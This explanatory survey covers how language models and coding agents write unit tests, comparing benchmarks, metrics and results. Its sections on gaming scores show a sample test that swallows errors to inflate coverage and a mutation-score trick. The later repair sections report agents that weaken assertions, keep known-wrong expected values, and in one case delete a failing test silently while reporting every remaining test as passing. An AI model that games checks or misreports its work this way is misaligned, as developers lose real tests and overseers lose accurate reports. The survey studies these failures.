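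If someone adds a test to Suite B asserting that a 20-kilogram standard parcel costs 45, the correct predictions would be yes, no and yes, because the test passes, executes no new lines, and catches the mutant that changed the weight limit. For the wrong assertion that an express parcel costs 17, the correct answer to the first question would be no, because the test would fail.

Bruches and colleagues got the correct answers for training by running the tests and a mutation tool for each language. Their dataset has 22,285 examples, including human-written tests that they had language models break on purpose. They took the training and validation examples from different projects so the model could not do well just by remembering a project.

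The resulting model had an average F1 score of 0.69 over the three predictions. F1 combines precision, the share of "yes" predictions that are right, with recall, the share of true "yes" cases that the model finds:

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

A model with 69% precision and 69% recall would have an F1 score of 0.69. About three in ten of its "yes" predictions would be wrong, and it would miss about three in ten of the tests it should have approved. F1 also depends on how common the "yes" cases are. If 60% of the new tests deserved a "yes", a program that always answered "yes" would get an F1 score of 0.75.

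This accuracy might be enough to discard some unpromising tests before running the rest. It is too low to replace execution in a benchmark like TestGenEval, where the top two models differ by 0.2 percentage points in coverage. Each prediction also gives only the direction of the change from adding one test, so the predictions would not give the score of a whole suite.

Bruches and colleagues also want to use the predictions as a reward for training models that write tests. That seems riskier, since a model trained on an imperfect reward can learn to write poor tests that receive good predictions.

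### Scores for test completion

When a model adds a test to an existing suite, TestGenEval uses a different set of measures:

```
pass@k                    = tasks where at least one of k attempts passes / all tasks
average pass@k            = average share of the k attempts that pass
coverage improvement      = coverage with the new test - coverage without it
coverage improvement@pass = the same, averaged only over tasks with a passing attempt
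```

If a model makes five attempts at a task and two pass, the task counts in full towards pass@5 but as 40% in average pass@5. The average is closer to what a developer would experience when trying the suggestions one by one.

Suppose the task is to extend Suite B. Adding a test that checks that a 25-kilogram parcel raises an error would increase coverage from five lines to six, or by 14 percentage points. The test with the 20-kilogram parcel would add no coverage, even though it is the only one of the two that catches the `>=` mutant.

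Jain and colleagues leave out the mutation score here because it takes a lot of computation and because the generated tests barely improve coverage. The first reason is good, but the second is weaker, because a test that adds no coverage can still check lines more thoroughly than the existing tests do. Bruches and colleagues cite a study at Meta in which engineers accepted many generated tests that caught more mutants without increasing line coverage. For a suite that the developers consider finished, this may be the main way a new test can still help.

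### How easy it is to game the scores

Jain and colleagues warn that calling every function without checking anything could earn a model 100% for both coverage and pass rate. With `shipping` this takes only a few lines:

```python
def test_everything():
    for weight in (3, 25):
        try:
            shipping(weight, True)
        except Exception:
            pass
```

The test runs all seven lines and ignores any error the function raises. It passes on the original code and on all five mutants in the table, and would also pass on the mutants that made Suite A crash.

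The warning that a model could game coverage by calling every function once is a little overstated for the benchmark's real files. One call follows only one path through a function, so calling each function once is usually not enough for full coverage. The tests also have to build valid objects before making those calls, which the models often failed to do. Gaming coverage would therefore still require solving a large part of the task.

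High coverage with weak checks does occur in practice, though. For one Java function, Wang and colleagues found that generated tests reached 100% line and branch coverage but a mutation score of only 4%. That case is extreme, but there was also a gap on average. On 100 solutions to LeetCode problems, the older tool EvoSuite reached 99.0% line coverage but a mutation score of 58.9%. Their own method, MutGen, which shows a model the mutants it has not yet caught, had slightly lower coverage (98.4%) but a mutation score of 89.1%. Judged by coverage alone, the two tools would have seemed about equally good. The gap between coverage and mutation score may be larger here than usual, because the study left out problems on which both tools caught every mutant.

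In their slides, Jain and colleagues call the mutation score "much harder to game" than coverage or pass rates. This is true of tests like `test_everything`. To catch most mutants, a test normally has to compare a calculated result with a specific value, and a model that cannot run the code has to work out that value.

The claim is weaker for a model that can run the code, because it can record the outputs and assert them, as EvoSuite does. MutGen does something similar when it repairs failed tests. It instructs the model to replace a wrong expected value with the one the program returned, or to change an assertion that something is true to one that it is false. Such tests are useful for regression testing, but a model can get a high mutation score with them without understanding what the code is for.

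A suite could also get a perfect mutation score without testing any behaviour. Cosmic Ray changes the source file on disk, so a test could compare that file's text with a stored copy. The test would pass on the original and fail on every mutant, including the equivalent ones. The low scores in the original experiments suggest that no model did this. A benchmark could defend against it by refusing tests that read the source file, and anyone who used the mutation score as a training reward would need such a defence.

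### Why the benchmark ranks by coverage

Jain and colleagues consider the mutation score more reliable, but they rank models by coverage because it takes much less compute to measure and was still low enough for every model to have plenty of room to improve. They add that the two scores are highly correlated.

Their results support this. Over the ten models, the correlation between coverage and mutation score is about 0.99. It is still about 0.98 between coverage@pass and mutation score@pass, so the two measures agree not only because a file with no passing tests gets zero on both. Ranking by mutation score instead of coverage would move Codestral 22B from third place to fifth, move Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 27B up one place each, and leave the other models, including the top two, in place.

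Ten models are a small sample, and two very weak ones contribute much of the correlation. The models' developers also had no particular reason to game the ranking. A developer who trained a model to do well on the benchmark could raise the coverage of its tests while their assertions got worse.

Ranking models by pass rate instead of coverage changes which one comes first. In the paper's results for full suites, GPT-4o has the highest coverage, Llama 3.1 405B has the highest any pass@1, and Codestral 22B has the highest all pass@1. The leaderboard on the TestGenEval web page ranks models by pass@1. It also calculates coverage from five samples per task at a higher temperature, which makes output more varied, so its figures are not directly comparable with the paper's.

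Ranking by coverage made sense for the models of 2024, whose main problem was getting tests to run. It will become less informative as models improve. On Wang and colleagues' LeetCode problems, every method covers at least 96% of the lines, but mutation scores range from 58% to 89%. If models reach similar coverage on TestGenEval's files, the benchmark will need to use the mutation score to distinguish them, even though it takes more compute.

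## What models score in a single attempt

When Jain and colleagues ran TestGenEval in 2024, the best model's tests executed about 35% of the code and caught about 19% of the planted bugs. Each of the ten models had one attempt per file, at a low temperature of 0.2. The number in most model names is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values learned in training.

| Model | Files with a passing test | Suites that pass in full | Line coverage | Mutation score |
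|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 7.5% | 35.2% | 18.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.1% | 17.7% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
| Codestral 22B | 72.7% | 26.8% | 33.0% | 14.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60.7% | 7.8% | 30.6% | 15.4% |
| Gemma 27B | 57.7% | 7.4% | 30.1% | 14.6% |
| DeepSeekCoder 16B | 63.7% | 23.0% | 28.2% | 12.1% |
| Gemma 9B | 42.1% | 3.5% | 20.2% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.5% | 3.1% | 14.1% | 6.8% |
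| CodeLlama 70B | 22.7% | 14.0% | 7.0% | 2.5% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 4.1% | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

Within a family, larger models did better. Llama 3.1's coverage more than doubled between 8 and 70 billion parameters, then rose by only 4.4 points at 405 billion. Size predicted performance less well across families. Codestral came within two points of Llama 3.1 405B with about an eighteenth of the parameters, while CodeLlama 70B, from the oldest family in the study, covered about a third as much code as Gemma 9B.

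Given the 95% interval of 3.1 points, Llama 3.1 405B is clearly ahead of GPT-4o and level with Codestral in the share of files with a passing test. The paper gives no interval for coverage, but GPT-4o's lead of 0.2 points is too small to rank it above Llama. GPT-4o's mutation score seems stable. *TestForge* (Jain and Le Goues, 2025) used a single GPT-4o attempt as the baseline for an agent, and the reported gain implies a baseline mutation score of about 18.4%.

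The most successful of the ten models failed on 27% of the files, but there were only 4.7% on which all ten failed. Some 2024 models therefore succeeded on many files where others failed. Models from the same family tended to succeed on the same files.

### More passing files but no more coverage

GPT-4o had fewer passing files than Llama 3.1 405B but made up for it by covering more of each one on average (54.9% against 47.9%). This could be partly because Llama also succeeded on some harder files, which lowered its average.

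That can't be the whole reason if Llama succeeded on roughly the same files as GPT-4o plus another 9% of the benchmark. If Llama had matched GPT-4o's coverage on the shared files, those alone would have brought its total to 35.1%. The additional files would have raised it further, since even importing a file covers some of its lines. Llama's actual total was 35.0%, so under this assumption it must have covered less of the shared files than GPT-4o did.

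Direct comparisons between models also favor GPT-4o. Jain and colleagues calculated how often each model beats the others, and found that GPT-4o won 79.6% of its comparisons while Llama won 72.8%. They also converted the results into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. GPT-4o's rating is 59 points higher than Llama's, which implies that it would win about 58% of contests between the two.

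The most likely explanation is the length of the suites. Jain and colleagues describe GPT-4o as verbose, and a long suite calls more functions, so it covers more of the file when the set-up works. But a wrong import or a mistake in the shared set-up code can make every test fail, however many there are. Codestral's results fit this explanation. It had a passing test on 72.7% of the files and the highest share of suites that passed in full, but its tests covered only 45.4% of the code in the files on which it succeeded.

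### Adding one test to an existing suite

Models did much better at test completion. The table shows pass@5 (the share of tasks solved within five attempts) and the average coverage gain in percentage points.

| Model | First test: pass@5 | Gain | Last test: pass@5 | Gain | Extra test: pass@5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral 22B | 61.7% | 24.0 | 74.3% | 0.4 | 75.7% | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% | 21.6 | 72.3% | 0.3 | 74.5% | 0.1 |
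| GPT-4o | 63.5% | 26.9 | 66.6% | 0.5 | 63.5% | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.4% | 18.7 | 61.9% | 0.5 | 61.2% | 0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.3% | 12.8 | 54.3% | 0.1 | 53.8% | 0.0 |

Existing tests helped the weaker models most. With one attempt to add a test, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a passing one on 31.8% of tasks and GPT-4o on 30.4%, although GPT-4o covered two and a half times as much code as Llama when they wrote full suites. This supports the suspicion that models copy the set-up from the existing tests.

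When GPT-4o's first test passed, it added 42.4 points of coverage, about as much as the developers' own first test. Codestral wrote a passing last test for 74.3% of the files, but no model's last test raised average coverage by more than 0.5 points.

Jain and colleagues conclude that models struggle to improve a nearly complete test suite, and found that the new tests mostly repeat checks of functions the suite already covers. The prompt asks for better coverage but doesn't list the uncovered lines, so the model has to find them by comparing a long source file with about 57 tests. The lines the developers missed are probably also harder to reach than average.

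GPT-4o's low result partly reflects the task, however, because a late test rarely adds much coverage, whoever writes it. The developers' first test covers about 40% of a file, and their complete suite covers about 80%, the higher of the two figures in the paper. The other 56 or so tests add about 0.7 points each on average. GPT-4o's last tests also added 0.7 points on the files where one passed. A better experiment would compare the model's last test with the developers' last test for the same file.

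### More attempts and more context

Jain and colleagues also generated 20 suites per file with Llama 3.1 8B. Coverage rose to 23.3%, about 10 points more than with one suite, and was still rising at 20. The paper doesn't specify whether this is the coverage of the best suite or of all 20 combined. Either way, it is lower than the 30.6% that Llama 3.1 70B reached with one suite.

For test completion, most of the gain came from the first five attempts. After 100 attempts, the model had written a passing test for about 80% of the first-test tasks and 90% of the others. These figures assume that someone runs the attempts to find out which ones work.

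Repeated attempts help less than they would if every problem were equally hard. On the last-test task, 43.2% of Codestral's attempts passed. If each attempt had that chance on every problem, at least one of five attempts would pass on 94% of problems. The actual figure was 74.3%, so Codestral must fail nearly every time on many problems.

Temperature had a surprisingly large effect on one model, CodeLlama 70B. It passed 0.9% of the last-test tasks at a temperature of 0.2, but 14.2% of its attempts passed at 0.8. The paper doesn't explain the increase. The full-suite results all come from the lower temperature, so they may understate what this model could do.

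Giving models more of the input improved test completion but hardly improved full test suites. Pass rates for completion rose with input length up to about 32,000 tokens, probably because a model adding to a suite needs to see both the code and how the existing tests use it.

### Is it just coding ability?

Models that write code well may also write tests well. Jain and colleagues compared models' TestGenEval scores with their scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and found a correlation of 0.86. They call this weak in the main text and moderate in the appendix, but it is high by most standards. A correlation that strong means HumanEval scores account for roughly three quarters of the variation in TestGenEval scores among these models.

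With ten models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.5 to 0.97. CodeLlama 7B, which did very badly on both benchmarks, probably raises the correlation. Gemma 9B was better at writing tests than its HumanEval score would suggest, and the CodeLlama models were worse.

TestGenEval scores correlated less with scores on TestEval, which measures test writing on LeetCode puzzles, than with scores on HumanEval. For example, Llama 3.1 70B and CodeLlama 70B both did well on TestEval, but on TestGenEval Llama 3.1 70B covered 30.6% of the code and CodeLlama 70B covered 7.0%. Gemma 9B did badly on TestEval because it didn't follow the requested format. The specialist coding models scored lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, than their TestGenEval results would suggest.

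Much of what TestGenEval measured in 2024 was general coding ability, though models that did well on small puzzles did not always do well on real files. Scores on the two kinds of task may not correlate in the same way for newer models, which solve nearly all of the small puzzles.

### Newer models on other benchmarks

Nobody appears to have published a score for a 2025 or 2026 model on all 1,210 files under the original conditions. Most of the evidence about single attempts by newer models comes from easier or different tasks.

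*TREAT* (2025) evaluated models on the SymPrompt-Python benchmark. GPT-5's tests covered 82.6% of lines and 81.8% of branches. Claude Sonnet 4's covered 77.0% and 73.5%, a small gain over the 73.2% and 70.3% of the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Asking models for all the tests in one reply may also limit their results. In *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B all wrote many more tests when the prompt asked about one method (a function belonging to a class) than when it asked about a whole class. Plain prompts also beat earlier, more elaborate techniques, by the widest margin with DeepSeek V3, though its training data may have included every project in the study.

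Al-Ahmad and colleagues provide the most detailed results for recent models. Between March and June 2026, they generated 4,000 test suites for 100 Python classes to compare prompts and models. The classes come from ClassEval, a benchmark that also supplies a human-written suite for each class.

Coverage was close to 100% whenever a suite ran, but many suites did not run. The table shows results averaged over the four prompts. The published mutation scores leave out suites that did not run, so the last column contains scores recalculated with those suites counted as zero.

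| Configuration | Suites that ran | Mutation score of those suites | Score with failures as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 82% | 88% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2, medium reasoning | 78% | 91% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, high thinking | 68% | 92% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 69% | 90% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% | 92% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low thinking | 62% | 91% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, extended thinking | 55% | 94% | 52% |
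| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 52% | 92% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46% | 94% | 43% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 17% | 94% | 15% |

The two ways of scoring give nearly opposite rankings. DeepSeek Chat has the highest mutation score if failed suites don't count and almost the lowest if they do. The most extreme result, 96.2% for DeepSeek Reasoner with one prompt, comes from just seven classes. Al-Ahmad and colleagues warn against concluding that the models beat the human testers, because each score covers a different set of classes.

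Some of the failures in the last column were not really the models' fault. In most of Claude's failed suites, the prompt had given the class name with the wrong capitalization, and Claude copied the import line exactly as written. A developer would fix that error in seconds. TestGenEval avoids the problem by supplying working import lines.

Extra reasoning mainly helped models write suites that ran. When GPT-5.2 used the study's own prompt, extra reasoning raised the number of working suites from 46 to 78. But on the 41 classes where suites worked both with and without extra reasoning, it lowered the mutation score by 1.4 points. The study's prompt had good mutation scores but produced the lowest share of working suites, 48.8%. The shortest prompt produced the highest, 57.1%.

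Longer suites didn't catch more bugs. With the study's own prompt, Claude Opus without extended thinking wrote about 56 tests per class and GPT-5.2 with reasoning wrote about 14, but their mutation scores differed by only four points. Across the suites that ran, the correlation between mutation score and line coverage was 0.11. In TestGenEval's original results, models with higher coverage also had higher mutation scores, but that pattern can't appear when nearly every suite has full coverage.

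These mutation scores are about five times GPT-4o's 18.8%, but they come from easier tasks, so they don't show that models have become five times better. One class is far smaller than a TestGenEval file with 58 functions, and most of the prompts listed known edge cases, whereas in TestGenEval the model has to find them itself. Leaving out the files where GPT-4o had no passing test raises its score to 29.4%, but the comparison is still unfair because the remaining files are much harder to test than the classes.

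### A newer model on TestGenEval's own files

In *Testuary*, Kammler and Sobania (2026) report the closest thing to an updated TestGenEval score. They prompted DeepSeek V4 Pro to write complete test suites for 45 of the benchmark's files, without giving it examples or feedback. The average suite covered 94.1% of the lines and 89.9% of the branches, and had a mutation score of 70.4%.

The model had more help than GPT-4o did in 2024, because a program repaired each test suite by removing failing tests and nonexistent imports. If the repair failed, the program prompted the model for a new suite, up to three times. The published scores are averages over the 25 accepted suites per file in each of three runs.

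The repairs fix test suites that the original benchmark would have scored as zero, so a fairer comparison is with GPT-4o's results on files where it had a passing test. On those files, its coverage was 54.9% and its mutation score was 29.4%, both far below the new figures. By the same rough estimate as before, the share of mutants caught in executed code also rose from 54% to 75%, which better imports alone would not produce.

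However, the 45 files may not represent the whole benchmark. Kammler and Sobania chose the files that run on Python 3.10 so they could include older tools in the comparison, and they do not name the projects. Astropy and xarray, a library for labelled data, each supply exactly 45 files to TestGenEval, so the subset might come from a single project. Even GPT-4o did fairly well on some xarray files. On one that Jain and Le Goues use as an example, its single attempt covered 68.9% of the lines and caught 47.4% of the mutants.

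The files were not trivial, though. They ranged from 170 to 5,701 lines, and Pynguin, an older search-based tool, covered only 44.4% of the lines and caught 11.7% of the mutants with an hour of search per file. Memorised tests could also have raised DeepSeek's score. Kammler and Sobania point out that memorisation doesn't bias their comparisons between methods, because the methods all use the same model, but it could still bias the comparison with the 2024 results.

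Even with these reservations, models have probably improved a lot since 2024, so the original finding that they cover only about a third of a real file is not a reliable description of current models. The size of the improvement across all 11 projects will remain unknown until someone runs a recent model on the full benchmark.

Kammler and Sobania also measured how much a strong model gains from more attempts. Combining the results of all 25 suites raised line coverage from 94.1% to 99.1% and the mutation score from 70.4% to 83.0%, and most of the gain came from the first five suites. On the most complex file, line coverage rose by more than 15 points and the mutation score by more than 20.

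## What changes when a model can run its tests

Many of the failures in the 2024 results were mistakes that running the test once would have exposed, such as a broken import or a mock with missing data. An agent, a model that can run commands and revise its work, can read the error message and fix the test as a developer would. This ability nearly doubled GPT-4o's mutation score on TestGenEval. However, an agent can also make a failing test pass without finding out whether the test or the code was wrong.

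### The feedback loop step by step

Suppose an agent has to test the `shipping` function, which charges 5 plus 2 per kilogram, doubles the price for express delivery, and rejects parcels over 20 kilograms.

1. The agent drafts a suite without running anything. One test expects a 3-kilogram standard parcel to cost 11, and another expects an express parcel of the same weight to cost 17.
2. It runs the suite. The import line names a file that doesn't exist, so no test runs. The agent finds the right file and corrects the line.
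3. It runs the suite again. The standard test passes, but the express test fails with a message that the function returned 22 instead of 17. The agent changes the expected value, rewrites the test or deletes it.
4. It requests a coverage report, which lists the line that raises the error for heavy parcels as missing. It adds a test with a 25-kilogram parcel.
5. In some systems it also gets a list of the mutants that no test caught. The mutant that turns `>` into `>=` is on the list, so the agent adds a test with a parcel of exactly 20 kilograms.
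6. It stops when it reaches a target, stops improving or uses up its budget.

A model that can run its tests can use the error messages to quickly fix much of what went wrong in 2024. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?* (Pasternak, Langley and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the record of OpenAI's agent Codex testing geometer, a Python geometry library. On the first run, 16 of the suite's 93 tests failed, then 3, then 1, then none. But error messages don't reveal tests that check nothing, because those tests pass.

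The model also has to be able to use the error message. In experiments with MutGen, the Java tool that shows a model the mutants its tests missed, Wang and colleagues sent each failing test back to Llama 3.3 70B with its error. The model repaired 52% of 1,254 failing tests on one set of problems and 47% of 2,742 on another. In a sample of 50 tests it couldn't repair, 74% still had a wrong assertion and the rest crashed on invalid inputs.

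A coverage report shows which functions and branches the test suite has missed, so the model doesn't have to work them out from a long file. But the report would not lead the model to try a 20-kilogram parcel, because that test executes no new lines.

Mutation feedback can reveal weak assertions, but according to *LLMLOOP* (2026) it needs a suite in which every test already passes. On the date-checking function from the section on scoring, MutGen caught every mutant after two rounds. A plain prompt without mutation feedback caught 53% of them and had not improved after four rounds.

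None of this feedback can tell the agent whether an express parcel ought to cost 22.

### TestForge on all 1,210 files

Jain and Le Goues built their agent, TestForge, on GPT-4o. It starts with the test suite from a single GPT-4o attempt and has up to 25 rounds to improve it. In these rounds, it can search the project, view up to 400 lines of a file at a time, edit the tests, run them and request a list of the lines they miss. It has to plan its next steps after each result. The agent is prompted to aim for broad coverage and write at least 20 tests.

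| Method | Files with a passing test | Line coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, single attempt | 64.0% | 34.8% | 18.4% |
| TestForge without the first draft | 79.0% | 42.1% | not reported |
| TestForge | 84.3% | 44.4% | 33.8% |

The paper calls the first measure pass@1, but it is the same as any pass@1 in the original benchmark.

Much of the gain in coverage came from files where the single attempt had produced no working test. Dividing coverage by the share of files with a passing test gives 54% for the single attempt and 53% for TestForge, so TestForge's working suites did not cover more on average. The newly solved files were probably harder and lowered TestForge's average, which would hide some improvement on the other files. On one xarray file, for example, TestForge added 16 tests to GPT-4o's 18 and raised coverage from 68.9% to 81.4%.

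The gain in mutation score is harder to explain. By the same rough estimate as in earlier sections, the share of mutants in executed code that the tests caught rose from 53% to 76%. Jain and Le Goues mention targeting code with low mutation scores in their introduction, but the feedback they describe consists of test results, coverage and the output of other commands. Perhaps an agent that can see what the code returns writes more exact assertions, or the minimum of 20 tests helped. Neither explanation fits the smaller comparison below, where the share hardly changed. I would rely more on the coverage figure than on the mutation score until somebody repeats the experiment.

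Even with feedback, about 190 files (15.7%) had no passing test. In the original experiments, at least one of the ten models succeeded on all but 4.7% of the files, so trying several models once each may solve more files than letting one model revise its work.

Most of the improvement comes from the feedback, not the first draft. TestForge still covered 42.1% of the code without the draft, when given one extra round to compensate. Coverage rose by almost 10 percentage points in the first 10 rounds and only slowly after that. The share of files with a passing test rose mostly in the first five rounds.

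TestForge cost $0.63 per file, or $762 for the whole benchmark, and took about seven and a half minutes per file. Each round cost roughly four cents, so the average run used about 16 of its 25 rounds. Jain and Le Goues couldn't afford to run CoverUp, an earlier system that works on one piece of a file at a time. They estimate that it would have cost about $2 per file.

The agent mostly edited and ran its tests and seldom searched the rest of the project. Its other commands were mostly short Python programs, which Jain and Le Goues think it used to check how the code behaves. So seeing its own errors may have helped GPT-4o more than seeing the project's other files would have, although an error message often contains the relevant fact about another file.

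### The comparison with older tools

Jain and Le Goues compared TestForge with two search-based tools, Pynguin and CodaMosa, on only 45 files because the tools require Python 3.10. CodaMosa adds a language model, here GPT-4o, when Pynguin's search stops making progress. Each tool had ten minutes per file.

| Method | Files with a passing test | Line coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pynguin | 60.0% | 24.0% | 4.2% |
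| CodaMosa | 62.2% | 30.2% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o, single attempt | 97.8% | 54.0% | 27.3% |
| TestForge | 100.0% | 60.0% | 31.6% |

The older tools crashed or failed to analyse the project on many files, and those files count as zero. Even on the files where they worked, TestForge's coverage was 20.9 points higher than Pynguin's and 12.2 points higher than CodaMosa's. CAT-LM, a small model trained on pairs of source and test files, scored 0% on all three measures, both here and on the full benchmark.

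These 45 files were much easier for GPT-4o than the rest of the benchmark, which left little room for feedback to help. TestForge's advantage over the single attempt was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Some evidence also suggests that all the files come from xarray, since Jain and Le Goues ran Pynguin only on this subset and illustrate Pynguin's tests with an xarray file.

### Testuary: many drafts, then two agents

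An agent that starts from a poor draft can use most of its budget repairing it. Testuary, the system that Kammler and Sobania tested on the 45 Python 3.10 files, instead starts from 25 drafts that DeepSeek V4 Pro writes independently of one another. A program repairs and merges the drafts, then removes redundant tests by looking for the fastest set that covers the same lines and branches as the merged suite and catches the same mutants.

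One agent then works on the uncovered lines and branches, and another on the uncaught mutants. Neither can edit the source file, and neither can measure a revised suite until its tests pass. Testuary keeps the best version so far and merges it with the suite from the previous stage, so a bad revision can't remove useful tests.

| Stage | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Mutation score | Tokens used so far |
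|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average single draft, repaired | 94.1% | 89.9% | 70.4% | 0.06 million |
| 25 drafts merged | 99.1% | 98.7% | 82.9% | 1.46 million |
| After the coverage agent | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 83.2% | 1.97 million |
| After the mutation agent | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 98.6% | 6.11 million |
| CoverUp, same model | 90.2% | 87.6% | 68.2% | 1.59 million |

The merged drafts beat CoverUp, which is itself an agent, and used slightly fewer tokens. Even the average repaired draft scored a little higher than CoverUp, though the difference was not significant. With a model this strong, running the tests and deleting those that fail is enough for high coverage on these files, and further coverage feedback adds about one point. Mutation feedback adds 15 points but uses about two thirds of all the tokens.

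The gap between Testuary and CoverUp was widest on the most complex quarter of the files, where Testuary's mutation score was 95.3% and CoverUp's was 47.6%.

Testuary's 98.6% and TestForge's 31.6% are not a fair comparison of the two designs, because the systems use different models. One repaired draft from DeepSeek already scores far higher than TestForge's finished suites. The measurements also differ. Pynguin's coverage is 24.0% in one paper and 44.4% in the other, at least partly because Kammler and Sobania gave it an hour per file instead of ten minutes. They wanted to run TestForge themselves, but its published code was no longer available.

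Costs are also hard to compare because Kammler and Sobania report only a total of $1,102.45 for development and all their experiments. That total covered three Testuary runs on each file as well as the other methods, so the average Testuary run must have cost less than about $8.

### Coding agents on whole projects

Developers are more likely to use a commercial coding agent than a research system such as TestForge. Pasternak and colleagues tested three: Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Cursor with Grok 4.6. They deleted the human-written tests from 240 open-source projects, 80 each in Python, C++ and Rust, and asked the agents to write replacements. The agents could run their tests but had no internet access. The researchers also renamed things in the code to make memorised tests less useful, although Codex still recognised some of the projects.

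| Author of the suite | Line coverage | Mutation score | Tests per project | Time per project | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 92.6% | 81.8% | 299 | 20 minutes | 6.5 million |
| Cursor | 91.3% | 77.6% | 162 | 10 minutes | 1.9 million |
| Codex | 87.3% | 72.4% | 47 | 2 minutes | 0.8 million |
| Human developers | 76.2% | 62.5% | 263 | – | – |

All three agents beat the developers on average, but their lead was smaller on larger projects. On projects of up to 1,000 lines, Codex's mutation score was 83.7% and the developers' was 67.4%. On projects of 5,000 to 10,000 lines, Codex scored 54.6% and the developers 56.6%, and only Claude Code, at 75.2%, was still far ahead. The median project has only 1,688 lines, all of which the agents could read. That is about one and a half times the length of an average TestGenEval file, which Jain and Le Goues put at 1,157 lines. All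 the agents did best in Python and worst in C++.

Claude Code got its high scores largely by writing many tests. Each of its tests covered 2.2 lines on average, compared with 3.7 for Cursor, 8.5 for the developers and 11.6 for Codex. It typically wrote about seven times as many tests as the developers did. The averages in the table are close because a few projects have very large human-written suites. For each mutant it caught, Claude Code used 7.3 times as many input tokens as Codex and took 8.5 times as long. Whether the extra nine points of mutation score justify the additional computation and the work of maintaining 299 tests probably depends on who has to maintain them.

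Pasternak and colleagues also had another model, Kimi K3, list important edge cases for each project. The agents' suites covered 72% to 89% of them, and the developers' suites covered 46%. This comparison may favour the agents, since one language model may well list the same edge cases that another would test.

In another experiment, the agents translated existing C++ tests into Rust for 50 projects whose code had already been translated. In 55% of the projects, the translated suite caught fewer mutants than the original. Suites that the agents wrote from the Rust code alone nearly always did at least as well as the translations.

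Pasternak and colleagues found no attempt to measure coverage in 376 of 675 Codex runs (55.7%). The agent ran its tests until they passed and then stopped, as the prompt had told it to. In 103 runs (15.3%), it left relevant code unread or knowingly skipped behaviour it could have tested. The study doesn't measure how much running the tests helped, because the agents could run them in every condition.

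A longer prompt helped somewhat. It told Codex to list every source file first, work out expected values independently of the output, and measure coverage once the tests passed. On 41 projects, line coverage rose from 92.2% to 96.4% and the mutation score from 70.0% to 73.6%. Pasternak and colleagues changed several things at once and ran the prompt only once per project, so it's unclear which instruction made the difference.

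### When a repair preserves a bug

When the `shipping` test fails because the function returned 22 instead of 17, the agent may have misread the code. But the developers may have meant to double only the charge for weight, in which case the test has found a bug. Changing the expected value from 17 to 22 makes the suite pass either way, but if the code has a bug, the test will then fail when someone fixes it.

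Some systems, including MutGen, make this change automatically. MockMill, the system in *Improving LLM-Driven Test Generation by Learning from Mocking Information* (2026), treats every failure as an error in the test, though users can inspect the failing tests. This approach suits regression testing, but the loop can't find bugs already in the code.

Pasternak and colleagues found evidence in 75 of the 675 Codex runs (11.1%) that the agent had kept a wrong expected value or weakened an assertion until it no longer checked the intended behaviour. In another run on geometer, Codex noted that the library returns 2πr² for the area of a circle instead of πr². It then wrote a test that requires an area of 8π for a circle of radius 2, twice the correct value. The prompt prohibited changes to the source code and required every test to pass, so Codex could not assert the correct area, but it could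 have left the assertion out.

In a run on another library, pyflwdir, Codex first wrote a test that correctly expected a particular error message when inputs were missing. The source code has a check meant to produce that message, but the check didn't stop the program, which crashed later when it tried to subtract missing values. Codex then changed the test to expect the crash. If a developer fixes the check, the revised test will fail.

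The 11.1% is a share of runs, and each run produced dozens of tests, so the share of bad assertions is probably much smaller. But the count includes only cases that left evidence in the record, and it covers one agent. Nobody has published a comparable figure for TestForge or Testuary.

An agent can also get rid of a failure by testing less. In the case study *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026), an agent replaced a strict check with one that was trivially true. After several failed attempts to repair another test, it deleted the test without saying so and reported that all the remaining tests passed. The study recommends requiring a person's approval before an agent changes an assertion or removes a test.

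More rounds of repair may make the problem worse. *Escaping the Self-Repair Trap* (2026) examined ChatAssert, a tool that writes assertions and repairs them over several rounds. Later rounds raised the share of assertions that passed, but the assertions that first passed in those rounds were worse at revealing faults. This could be partly because the difficult cases are left for later rounds, and any method would do worse on them.

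*LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a literature review, argues that repairing a test's set-up and changing its expected value need different kinds of evidence. This seems right, because an import error shows that the import is wrong, while a failed assertion shows only that the test and the code disagree. An agent could safely fix imports and mocks on its own, but before changing an expected value it should have evidence other than the code's output, such as a comment in the code or an independent calculation.

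### When the score becomes the target

Mutation feedback has the same weakness. Suppose the delivery company meant to refuse parcels of 20 kilograms or more, so the original `>` is a bug and the `>=` mutant is the correct program. If an agent is told that this mutant survived, it will add a test requiring a 20-kilogram parcel to cost 45. The new test raises the mutation score but makes the suite fail the correct program.

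Kammler and Sobania also score Testuary on the same Cosmic Ray mutants that guided its mutation agent. CoverUp had no access to mutants, so part of Testuary's 30-point lead comes from working on the mutants used for scoring. Testuary's 83.2% from before the mutation agent started is a fairer basis for comparison. Researchers could find out how much of the remaining gain is real by hiding half of the mutants from the agent and scoring it on those, or by using real bugs from developers' code.

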